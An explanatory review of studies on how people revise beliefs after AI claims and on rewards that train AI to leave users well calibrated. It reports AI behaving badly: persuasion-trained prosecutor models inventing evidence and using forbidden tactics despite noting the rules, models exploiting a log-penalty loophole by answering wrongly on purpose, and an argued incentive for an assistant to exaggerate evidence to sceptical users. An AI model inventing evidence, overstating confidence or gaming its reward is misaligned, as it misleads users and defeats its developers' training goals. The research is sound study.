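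When the AI agreed with participants who were already at least 90% sure that someone was over 21, their answers changed by less than one point on average. Nearly certain participants changed their answers much more when the AI contradicted them. Among those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less, the average rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. Among those who were nearly certain that the person was over 21, it fell from 97.6% to 77.6%. But participants who started just on the other side of 50% from the AI moved by only about 8 points.

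Bayes' rule predicts the opposite pattern. The AI said "over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, a likelihood ratio of about 2.75. Multiplying odds by 2.75 makes a big difference to someone near 50% but hardly any to someone near zero. The table shows the effect of the message "More likely Over 21":

| Belief before the message | Bayes' rule | Participants' average | Threshold rule |
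|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% | 32% | 29% |
| About 45% | 69% | 53% | 54% |
| About 95% | 98% | Almost no change | 95% |

Not knowing how accurate the AI was doesn't explain the difference. The researchers told half the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and reminded them in every round how often it correctly recognised people over 21 and people under 21. These participants changed their beliefs in much the same way as the rest.

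Kovach and colleagues also tried a looser version of Bayes' rule, in which people can give too much or too little weight to the AI and to their own opinion. Even with the best-fitting weights, a belief of 2.5% rises only to about 10% under this rule.

The threshold rule in the last column works differently. It assumes that people take "More likely Over 21" to mean that the probability should be at least some threshold. Anyone already above the threshold stays put, and anyone below it moves part of the way there:

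new belief = w × old belief + (1 − w) × threshold

Here w is the weight people give to their old belief. The best fit for this message has a threshold of 68% and a w of 0.59, so the people furthest from the threshold move most. In a related model, the contraction rule, everyone moves towards a fixed belief of about 85%. That model wrongly predicts that someone at 95% will become less sure when the AI agrees with them.

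The looser Bayesian model accounted for 42% of the predictable variation in people's answers, the contraction rule for 91% and the threshold rule for 95%. With the threshold fixed at 50% and only w left to estimate, the threshold rule still accounted for 91%. But participants differed widely. They left their answer unchanged 79% of the time, and 32 of them never changed one. When the researchers fitted the models to each person separately, the threshold rule did better than the looser Bayesian model for 62% of participants. The average jump of 29 points may therefore come partly from people who ignored the AI and partly from people who switched sides.

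### Is a confident guess like a worldview?

Participants typically took four seconds to judge a face, and someone who misjudged one had only that judgment to reconsider. The resident who accepts a forecast of 46°C has to revise what they believe about the evening breeze, the older neighbours' stories and how much a new temperature record can exceed the old one.

The participants' near-certainty was also poorly supported. Their first guesses were on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time, yet one guess in seven was at 96% or higher. If they sensed they were overconfident, a large change was partly reasonable. A person who says 2.5%, but knows that such guesses turn out wrong about 15% of the time, should end up at about 32% after the AI's message, as participants did on average. This can't be the whole explanation, because people near 50% still moved much less than Bayes' rule implies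 they should.

Under the threshold rule, an old belief close to zero contributes almost nothing to the new one, so a claim that starts at 1 in 100,000 ends at about 28%, and so does a claim that starts at 1 in a billion. If an assistant with no checks said that 46°C was more likely than not, a resident who followed the rule would give it a 28% chance when the forecast justifies 8%. The face experiment can't show whether people really behave like this, because its 0-to-100 slider doesn't separate one chance in a thousand from one in a billion.

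Kovach and colleagues also found little sign that a contradiction made people trust the AI's next message less, whereas Collins and colleagues had found that an unexpected claim made people less willing to believe the same speaker's next one. Perhaps people who are unsure of what they saw don't blame the AI for a disagreement.

### Conspiracy theories

Conspiracy beliefs are closer to a worldview. People have often held them for years, can give reasons for them, and may connect them to a general distrust of governments or companies. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI substantially reduced such beliefs, and that the effect remained two months later. They didn't know whether people had responded to the AI's evidence, its apparent neutrality or its friendly manner.

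To find out, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed these features one at a time. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. An AI summarised it in a sentence, and the participant rated how likely the sentence was to be true, from 0 to 100. The participant then discussed the theory with an AI that argued against it, and rated the sentence again. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, belief before the conversation averaged about 82. It then fell by these amounts:

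| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the original conversation | 10.9 points |
| Told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to be brief, which halved the length of its replies | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

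Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the AI still told people that the theory was false, but used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy. If people had mainly been deferring to a machine they thought objective, they should have changed their minds nearly as much without the facts. Rapport doesn't seem to have mattered much either. The AI that merely informed people did far less to build rapport than the original, but changed their minds just as much.

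In a second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's reasons, and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. After adjusting for starting beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimate that the message kept 79% of the conversation's effect. The figure could be anywhere from 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth may add something. Still, an assistant that can send only one message can achieve much of the effect of a conversation by tailoring that message to the person's reasons.

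Authority and rapport may have effects too small for these experiments to detect. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the original effect. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust. But across three pooled experiments, even people with fairly low trust moved about 11 points further than those who had discussed something else. The instruction to avoid evidence removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so it is unclear which matters most.

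Participants also rated how important the theory was to their understanding of the world. Those who called it very or extremely important still lowered their belief by 8 points in the first experiment, averaged over the versions that used evidence. In the second, the conversation reduced belief by 9.8 points more than the unrelated chat did among these people, and by 14.7 points more among everyone else. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the idea that other beliefs help support a central one.

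### Advisers that are always wrong

People who are persuaded by evidence could also be persuaded by false evidence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

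In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, the helpful AI persuaded 95% of them. The unhelpful AI persuaded 61%, even after they had seen it get all four earlier questions wrong. In the second experiment, participants weren't told the right answers, and the two AIs persuaded 90% and 89%.

The third experiment was a harder test. For the last question, the researchers chose the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded the following shares of participants:

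| | AI that had been right four times | AI that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare statement of the answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare statement of the answer, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time talked almost half of the participants out of a correct answer they had been nearly sure of. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so a bad record probably doesn't make an AI more persuasive. Overall, conversation persuaded 42% of people and a bare statement 17%, so most of the AI's effect came from its arguments, even though they supported a false answer.

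The fourth experiment used a newer model and compared it with human advisers. The AI persuaded people in 83% of conversations, and the advisers did in 65%. People trusted the AI from the start, and a good record raised that trust only a little, if at all. In the first conversation, before it had any record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, while human advisers persuaded 50%.

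Participants could tell good advice from bad somewhat. In the first four rounds of the third experiment's conversations without feedback, the AI persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48% of the time. But people who rejected its false claims didn't become more suspicious of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that they may have been sure enough to keep their answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. The king of Siam made the opposite mistake when he stopped trusting the ambassador because of a true claim.

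Participants couldn't tell whether the AI was making mistakes or trying to mislead them, even when feedback showed that it was unreliable. Those who said they knew more physics, logic or probability gave better first answers but were no harder to mislead. Participants who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

### When true claims have an advantage

If true claims were generally easier to argue for, people might end up with accurate beliefs even without checking anything. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the truth of the AI's answer was unrelated to its record. Among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, the AI was about as persuasive when it argued for a falsehood as when it argued for the truth. Among people who were 90% confident, it persuaded an estimated 77% of those who were wrong and 60% of those who were right, an advantage of about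 17 percentage points for true answers.

The advantage came mostly from confident people who were right and held their ground. They may have known enough to spot a bad argument. The advantage appeared only in conversation, perhaps because a false position is hard to defend at length. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-ten size. The answer is day nine. When the researchers told the AI to argue for day five, it gave up that position in 54% of conversations.

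An AI that is honestly mistaken might not have this difficulty. In these experiments, the AI usually had the right answer but had been instructed to argue against it. A model that forecasts 46°C because it misread the weather data may defend that forecast as fluently as a correct one. The advantage of arguing for the truth may also shrink as models get better at arguing. In the last conversation of the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded 65% of people of the truth and 33% of falsehoods, while the AI persuaded 78% of the truth and 63% of falsehoods, a difference that might be due to chance.

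### More facts, less accuracy

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Of eight styles of argument, presenting a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the researchers only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values were less effective. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

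Most of the claims were accurate, but the proportion was lower under the information style, which called for more claims. For one version of GPT-4o, fact-checking rated 62% of claims accurate under that style and 78% under the others. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the replies most likely to persuade, which made some of the models more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors more likely arose because a model producing 25 claims in one conversation runs out of true ones it can easily retrieve. The number of claims swayed people, and few of them could have checked so many in a conversation that averaged nine minutes.

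The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer errors. The opinions were also about policy, where nobody can say how much a person should have changed their mind. But the result suggests that if an assistant keeps adding evidence for a forecast the resident finds unbelievable until the resident gives in, it may use weak or false claims. The resident will then be persuaded whether or not the forecast is right.

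### Evidence within reach

People judge an AI's claims more carefully when they can easily look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI's true-or-false verdict, its percentage certainty, and two documents it had used. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it takes to build. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, some an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and some neither.

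In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues review, people followed links to an AI's sources 10–28% of the time. In Warren and colleagues' own study, the documents were one click away on the same page, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the AI's explanation in 52%. They accepted 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation changed how often they accepted its verdicts.

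Half of the AI's verdicts were right, compared with about two-thirds of the verdicts that people accepted. The documents probably helped people tell which verdicts were right, but every participant had access to them, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. People who trusted the AI less used the evidence more. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants' written comments suggest that they took statistics as a sign of credibility instead. If so, an AI could make itself seem more credible by inventing precise figures.

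Explanations may discourage people from checking. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those who saw one. An accurate summary saves time, but a reader who reads only the summary won't find out if the AI has misread its source.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

The assistant's report of a 90% chance helps only if the resident can tell how reliable the assistant's 90% estimates are. Warren and colleagues found that people accepted 63% of verdicts when the AI's stated certainty was above 50%, and 47% when it was below. But the researchers had deliberately made the AI no more likely to be right when its stated certainty was high, so people treated the number as informative before they had any reason to. This habit is sensible when the AI is calibrated, but it leads people to put too much trust in overconfident models like those Wang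 and colleagues tested.

People can sometimes judge an adviser's quality without being told the right answers. Jones and colleagues describe a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) in which people estimated the dates of historical events and received advice as a range of years. A range from 1100 to 2020 clearly shows that the adviser doesn't know, but an AI that argues fluently for one of two answers gives no such sign. Jones and colleagues also discuss a study by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) in which people without feedback came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Relying on agreement works if people are usually right to begin with, but it doesn't help when an AI is right about something they consider impossible, because the AI then necessarily disagrees with them.

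Even experts have trouble combining an AI's probabilities with their own judgement. Kovach and colleagues recount an experiment in which radiologists saw X-rays alongside an AI's probabilities for various conditions. The AI didn't improve their diagnoses on average, because they gave its predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between its information and theirs.

People learn most reliably from feedback, and weather forecasts provide it every day. After a few months, the resident could learn whether the assistant's 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten. But nearly all of those forecasts would be about ordinary weather, and none of these experiments tested whether people can apply what they learn from ordinary claims to an extraordinary one.

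### Why the results differ

Kovach and colleagues found that the most confident people moved furthest. Jones and colleagues found that confident people were the hardest to persuade, but they counted only people who changed sides. Someone who goes from 2.5% to 32% has moved a long way but would not count as persuaded in that study.

Jones and colleagues also measured changes in confidence, and these agree better with the face experiment. On their scale, zero confidence means that both answers seem equally likely, so a person who is 95% confident in one answer gives the other a 2.5% chance. The most sceptical participants in the face experiment also started at 2.5%, and a bare message from the AI moved them by 29 points. In the third experiment on advisers, a bare answer moved people by about 20 points when there was no feedback, and a conversation moved them by 35 to 42.

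Conspiracy beliefs were much harder to shift. In the face experiment, four words about a photograph produced the change from 2.5% to 32%, which is what Bayes' rule would give for a likelihood ratio of about 18. The conversations about conspiracy theories, with some 26 factual claims each, changed people's beliefs as if the evidence had a likelihood ratio of about 2. These figures are crude because they treat a group's average as one person's belief, but the gap between them is large.

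The difference is probably that participants had reasons for their conspiracy beliefs and almost none for their guesses about faces. People may give up a mere impression because an AI disagrees, but when they have reasons, they want to know what is wrong with those reasons. That would explain why the AI had so little effect without evidence. The resident's doubts about 46°C are more like the conspiracy beliefs in this respect, so the assistant should explain why the breeze will fail this time instead of relying on its own reputation. But the experiments also differed in their subjects, participants and AI models, and no one has yet varied only how well a belief is connected to others.

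This doesn't mean that people recognise good evidence. Costello and colleagues had the AI argue only against conspiracy theories. In Jones's and Hackenburg's experiments, arguments that seemed well informed persuaded people even when they contained falsehoods.

### The experiment that is missing

None of the studies discussed here tested how people respond to true claims they consider almost impossible. The people in the conspiracy experiments thought their theories were about 80% likely, so they already gave the AI's position about a 20% chance. The experiments with faces and physics puzzles produced more extreme opinions, but about ordinary matters such as a stranger's age, and nobody thinks it's impossible for a stranger to be 22.

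The closest test comes from Jones and colleagues' experiments, in which some participants were 90% confident of a wrong answer when the AI argued for the right one. On the scale used, that meant they gave the right answer about a 5% chance. An estimated 77% of them came to accept it, which shows that people can give up a confident mistake when an AI explains it. But a 5% chance is 5,000 times higher than the resident's 1 in 100,000, and the participants knew that one of the two answers had to be right.

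The participants were also in a setting where surprising claims were often true. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, so an AI that contradicted one of those answers had a good chance of being right. By contrast, only 90 out of 1,090 unchecked forecasts of 46°C are true. If residents responded to these forecasts as the confident participants responded to the AI, they would believe about 69 of the 90 true ones and 600 of the 1,000 false ones. Only about 10% of the forecasts they believed would be true, hardly better than the 8% among all the forecasts.

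## Training an AI so that its users end up with accurate beliefs

If people believe a well-argued falsehood almost as readily as the truth, one remedy is to train the AI to write reports that leave readers with accurate beliefs. A developer could show a reader the forecast of 46°C, ask how likely the reader now thinks it is, wait for the week to pass, and reward the AI if the reader's answer was accurate. Over many forecasts, the AI should learn to write reports that lead readers to well-calibrated probabilities. Researchers have tried this with trivia questions. But when users think a claim is impossible, the same reward can train the AI to exaggerate.

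### Rewarding the AI for its reader's forecast

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, started from the observation that language models state false claims as confidently as true ones. They turned trivia questions into requests for a paragraph on the subject, and Llama 2 7B, a small open model, wrote the paragraphs. A reader then saw the question and the paragraph and gave a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward was:

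reward = log (probability the reader gave the true answer)

The log score gives the model the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader assigns to the true answer, so the model scores −0.51 if the reader assigns it 60% and −2.30 if the reader assigns it 10%. Because the log score is a proper scoring rule, a model with a 60% chance of being right will score higher on average if its paragraph leaves the reader at 60% than if it makes the reader certain.

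Llama 2 rarely expressed doubt, so at first there was little for the reward to reinforce. The researchers added an earlier training step in which Llama 2 wrote several paragraphs for each request and a larger model summarised them, stating more confidence in the claims that appeared more often. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the summary would strongly favour Alt-J and mention Blur as a possibility. Llama 2 learned to write like these summaries before training with the reward began.

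The second step was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that score well. Asking people for a forecast after every paragraph would have been too slow, so Band and colleagues trained two models to stand in for the reader. One listed the answers the paragraph suggested, and the other gave each a probability.

They then tested the result on human readers, and compared it with a model that they had rewarded only for getting the answer right:

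| Training | Readers' accuracy | Average gap between readers' confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | 59.6% | 40 points |
| Summaries only | 57.4% | 16 points |
| Summaries, then reward for the reader's forecast | 60.1% | 12 points |

The readers were right about equally often under both kinds of training, but the new training gave them a much better idea of when to doubt the model. The benefit shrank on unfamiliar subjects. With simulated readers, the gap was 11 points on trivia, 21 on science exam questions and 34 on biomedical questions written by experts. Even 34 points was smaller than the 62-point gap for the model rewarded for right answers. But an unprecedented forecast is also very different from the training questions, so the benefit may shrink there too.

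### Listeners who accept or reject an answer

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simpler listener that could only accept or reject an answer. One model answered 10,000 trivia questions ten times each, and a second model, the listener, judged whether each answer sounded believable. Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one ranked highest, rejecting a right answer ranked lower, and accepting a wrong one ranked lowest. The researchers then trained the first model to prefer answers with higher-ranked outcomes.

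Five people then judged about 80 answers from the model before training and about 80 from the trained version. They accepted fewer wrong answers from the trained version (17, down from 32) and about as many right ones (30, compared with 31). The trained model also admitted ignorance more often, giving no answer to 25% of the questions in a larger test without human judges, up from 1% before training. It could be rude when it was sure. In one case it added "Duh." after answering, with 100% confidence, that the attack on Pearl Harbor took place in December.

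Both teams told their listeners to ignore what they already knew. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also hid the answer from the simulated listener, and left out about 20 questions per model because the human judges knew the answers. Setting prior knowledge aside makes sense in a study of how wording conveys confidence, but it excludes people like the resident, whose existing beliefs are the problem.

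### Simulated listeners that can be fooled

A model that learns from a simulated listener may learn to satisfy only that listener. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a game in which a speaker describes one of three pictures of coloured shapes and a listener has to pick it out. When the speaker could use only 15 words, listeners it had not trained with chose correctly 80% of the time. When it could use about 51,000 words and word fragments, the listener it had trained with chose correctly on 94% of new pictures, but new listeners did so only 36% of the time, barely better than guessing. Only 1% of the words this speaker used related to the shapes, and the rest were nonsense that its training listener happened to interpret correctly.

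Wang and colleagues traced the problem to overconfidence. A listener model should spread its probability across the possible referents of a meaningless sentence, but this one put nearly all of it on one. Averaging 30 separately trained listeners helped, because they interpreted nonsense differently and the speaker had to use language that all of them interpreted correctly. About 48% of the speaker's words were now relevant, and it did nearly as well with new listeners as with the old ones. Randomly switching off parts of a single listener, which imitates a group with less computation, didn't help.

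An assistant that trains with a simulated resident could similarly find phrases that make the simulation believe in 46°C but don't persuade real residents. Using thirty simulations might not prevent this if they all learned from the same data and have the same flaws.

### Scoring the AI's own confidence

Since 2025, many researchers have left out the listener and scored the model's own stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracted a Brier penalty based on its stated confidence, which is equivalent to the reward Guo and colleagues used. They tested the model on questions that require combining facts from several passages, with some of the passages removed. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for a model rewarded only for right answers, and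 the two models were about equally accurate.

Replacing the Brier penalty with a log penalty can make a model score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose. If a model is 50% sure of its answer and says so, its expected score is 0.5 points for correctness minus a log penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states zero confidence in it, it scores 0. Under the Brier penalty, the honest answer has an expected score of 0.25, and trying to answer correctly always scores better on average than giving an answer that is certainly wrong.

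In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a small model's accuracy fell from 63% to 20% on easy questions and from 21% to 2% on hard ones when they trained it with a log penalty. A model trained with such rewards may answer "Unknown" with zero confidence instead of attempting the question. When they rewarded only calibration, not correctness, accuracy fell almost to zero on every set of questions.

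The loophole exists because the model chooses an answer and then states the probability that it is correct. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a log score to train a model's confidence in an answer it has already given, so the model can't swap in a worse one. Band's reward also avoids the loophole, because it depends on the probability the reader gives the true answer, whatever the model wrote. A fixed question such as "Will the town reach 46°C next week?" avoids it too.

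*RL-ARC* (October 2026) still uses the Brier score but draws on the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final prediction. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) may be more useful for rare events because it trains models to reason about a range of possible answers. A model that gives only its most likely answer could forecast an ordinary week with 92% confidence and leave out the 8% chance of 46°C.

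*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trains models that judge pictures and gives them a bonus when their reasoning leads a second model, the listener, to the right choice. Accuracy improved, but the bonus rises linearly with the listener's confidence above 50%, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. If a model is 60% sure of its choice, its expected bonus is 0.06 if it makes the listener 60% confident and 0.30 if it makes the listener certain. A reward like this would teach an assistant to overstate its confidence in every forecast it considers more likely than not.

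### Giving the listener a prior

Band's simulated reader forms its forecast from the question and the paragraph, with no separate input for the user's prior belief. It needs that input when the claim seems impossible to the user. The assistant's forecast, with its likelihood ratio of 9,000, should raise a user's probability for the claim to 8% if it started at 1 in 100,000, or to 90% if it started at 1 in 1,000.

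*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the listener a prior and measures how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth. This distinguishes misleading someone from merely changing their mind. Using the measure in training reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other models. But in the paper's tasks, the speaker knows facts such as whether a house has a garage, and in its formal model the listener accepts nearly everything the speaker states as true. The resident has to judge an uncertain forecast, and may well give the evidence too little weight.

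A small change to the odds rule can represent that:

new odds = old odds × (stated likelihood ratio)^k

If k is 1, the listener follows Bayes' rule. If k is ½, the listener multiplies the odds by the square root of the stated ratio, which counts half of the evidence on a logarithmic scale. If the resident does this when the assistant honestly states a ratio of 9,000, the resident multiplies the odds by only about 95 and ends at a probability of 0.1%.

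Forecasts like this one come true 8% of the time, so a reward for accurate final beliefs is highest when the resident ends up giving this forecast an 8% chance. To bring that about, the assistant has to state 81 million, whose square root is 9,000.

Another proper scoring rule wouldn't fix this, because every such rule gives the best expected score to a belief of 8%. These rules reward whoever states the probability for stating it honestly. Here the resident states it, but the assistant chooses what the resident hears, so the rule rewards the assistant for producing an accurate belief even if it has to misstate the evidence to do so.

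If a user treats any stated ratio as though it were raised to the power k, the assistant earns the most reward by stating the honest ratio raised to the power 1/k. For example, if the honest ratio is 9,000 and the user counts the evidence double, the assistant would state a ratio of about 95. The assistant also has an incentive to misstate the evidence if the user's prior is wrong. If the user starts at 1 in 1,000,000 when the right figure is 1 in 100,000, the assistant earns the most reward by stating a ratio of 90,000, though it could instead have explained why the starting figure was too low.

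A real assistant would be unlikely to write "81 million", but it might drop its caveats, pile up weak supporting facts or call the evidence overwhelming. John defends this kind of shading, and the assistant could learn it without anyone deciding that it was justified. It has the same drawbacks here. A trusting neighbour who took the 81 million at face value would be 99.9% sure of 46°C, and if the resident began to count only a quarter of the evidence, the assistant would need to state 6.6 quadrillion.

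These figures depend on a simple rule that real people may not follow. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment with faces, a similar rule fitted people's answers poorly. But the AI can have an incentive to misstate the evidence under other rules too, whenever an honest report would lead the listener to the wrong belief and the AI can predict the mistake.

Some evidence suggests that exaggeration can work on real people. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people would use an AI's advice, then adjusted the confidence the AI displayed. In four tasks with hundreds of participants, people could make better final predictions when the AI appeared more confident than it was. However, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that overconfident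 AI led people to accept more wrong advice, underconfident AI led them to reject more right advice, and both made the results worse. Perhaps exaggeration helps only when someone has fitted it to a particular group's habits, which would be hard to do for all the users of a public assistant.

### Paying an AI to change beliefs

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied a cruder reward. They used 1,221 criminal cases heard at the Old Bailey, a London court, between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and had three rounds to persuade a larger model, playing the juror, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was essentially how much the juror's belief in guilt rose. A neutral juror started at 50%, while a stubborn one started at 10% and was told to change its mind reluctantly.

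Prosecutors learned to raise a stubborn juror's belief by 86 points, compared with 37 to 49 before training, but they also learned to invent evidence. Their false claims against stubborn jurors rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. One trained prosecutor made up evidence in 73% of games with a neutral juror and in nearly all games with a stubborn one. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, it cited invented surveillance video from a pub, although its instructions told it to be honest about what it presented.

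Some of these inventions may have been mistakes rather than lies. As training went on, the false claims became more obvious, but the models became worse at recognising them as false, especially when asked in the middle of the trial. Fabrication was also easier because the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Training with a juror that could check the file might have made the prosecutor more careful.

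Wei and colleagues tried several remedies on two sizes of prosecutor. Some acted before the reward training, others during it:

| Remedy | Fall in forbidden tactics per game, smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted and forbidden tactics, before reward training | 6% | 14% |
| The list, plus practice on its own honest arguments | 19% | 27% |
| The list, plus practice on a stronger model's honest arguments | 45% | 16% |
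| The list, plus a penalty during reward training | 57% | 55% |
| The list, the stronger model's arguments and the penalty | 72% | 61% |

Instructions and good examples quickly lost their effect once the researchers rewarded the prosecutor only for changing the juror's belief. The model would note in its reasoning which tactics were forbidden and then use them anyway. Training it to spot false claims made it nearly perfect at that task but hardly changed how many forbidden tactics it used.

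The penalty's effect lasted better, but it made the prosecutor somewhat less persuasive. It mostly reduced coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what probability to believe, and was less effective against distortion and invention. One reason may be that the penalty was 0.3 for each kind of forbidden tactic in a game, however often the prosecutor used it, so after inventing one piece of evidence, the prosecutor could invent more without further penalty.

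Wei's reward rose with the juror's belief in guilt, whether or not the defendant was guilty. A reward for accuracy would instead fall once that belief exceeded what the evidence justified. Suppose the full evidence justifies a 70% belief in guilt, but a stubborn juror who hears it presented honestly reaches only 30%. Wei's reward would be highest if the prosecutor pushed the juror to 100%. An accuracy reward would be highest at 70%, but it would still reward any trick that moved the juror from 30% to 70%. The experiment is therefore a reason to worry about accuracy rewards too, though it didn't test one and the incentive to use tricks would probably be weaker.

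### Scoring beliefs near zero

Even if the AI never exaggerated, the choice of scoring rule would decide whether it learned anything about very small probabilities. The table shows how much a mistaken probability costs on average, compared with stating the true one:

| True chance | Stated chance | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.004 |
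| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.000001 | Infinite |

The Brier score penalizes errors about small probabilities as lightly in training as it does in forecasting contests, so random variation would easily obscure the training signal. For understating the risk a hundredfold, the log penalty is about 3,700 times the Brier penalty, and only about a sixth of the log penalty for saying 60% when the true probability is 50%.

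Band and colleagues trained with the log score but didn't use it for evaluation, because one reader who gave the true answer zero probability would have made the average infinite. An infinite penalty would also be unfair to an assistant whose user starts out giving the true answer exactly zero probability and won't change their mind.

A developer can avoid this by setting a minimum probability. One of Tan and colleagues' log rewards gave the model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, as long as its confidence stayed above about 0.5%. That limit is too high here, because it treats 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 alike. For a fixed question about 46°C, where the model can't choose a worse answer, a minimum of one in a million would still distinguish those two probabilities and limit the penalty to about 14.

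Tan and colleagues also tested a hybrid that scores a right answer as q and a wrong one as q + log(1 − q), where q is the stated confidence. It doesn't reward deliberate mistakes, and it acts like the log score near 100% but like half the Brier score near zero. The penalty for overconfidence therefore depends on how the question is worded. If the assistant states its confidence that the town will not reach 46°C, saying 99.999% when it should say 99.9% lowers its expected score by about 0.004. If it states the chance that the town will reach 46°C, the same mistake barely changes the score.

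The log score also gives the assistant a stronger incentive to exaggerate. An assistant that honestly states 9,000 to the resident who counts half the evidence loses about 0.29 points under the log score, as much as it would lose by saying 60% on fourteen occasions when the correct probability was 50%. Under the Brier score, it loses less than it would from one such mistake. A developer who switches to the log score to train small probabilities therefore has a greater need to separate the assistant's honesty from the user's reaction.

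Training is also harder because the assistant rarely forecasts 46°C. It does so only 1,090 times in the ten million imaginary weeks, so a training set of random weeks would include about one such forecast per 9,000 weeks. Developers could include more of them, but would have to weight the scores to compensate, or the model would learn that 46°C is common.

### Designs that might avoid exaggeration

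One option is to score the assistant's own probability separately from the user's. Damani's and Tan's experiments show that scoring a model's stated confidence works on ordinary questions, but they didn't involve a sceptical listener. Adding the two scores would still leave some incentive to exaggerate. If both are log scores with equal weight, the assistant scores best by telling the resident a ratio of about 14,000, which implies a 12% chance of 46°C instead of 8%.

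The developer could remove the incentive by recording the assistant's probability before the assistant learns anything about the user, scoring that number only against the actual weather, and copying it into the report unchanged. The assistant could still report 8% honestly but add an alarming explanation, so the explanation needs its own safeguards.

One option would be to allow only supported claims. Wei's penalties were a partial test of this, and they reduced invention without ending it. A stricter system could penalize every false claim, or let the assistant cite only entries from a list of checked facts. But an assistant could still mislead without inventing anything, by mentioning the genuine signs that point to 46°C and leaving out the rest. The rule would have to cover omissions too, for example by making the assistant report every check it ran.

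Developers could also vary the listeners, so that the assistant can't exaggerate to a sceptic without misleading someone else. Suppose half of the listeners count the evidence in full, the other half count only half of it, and the assistant can't tell them apart. The assistant again earns the most reward by reporting a ratio of about 14,000, far below 81 million. But the trusting listeners then end at 12% and the sceptical ones at about 0.1%, so neither group ends at 8%.

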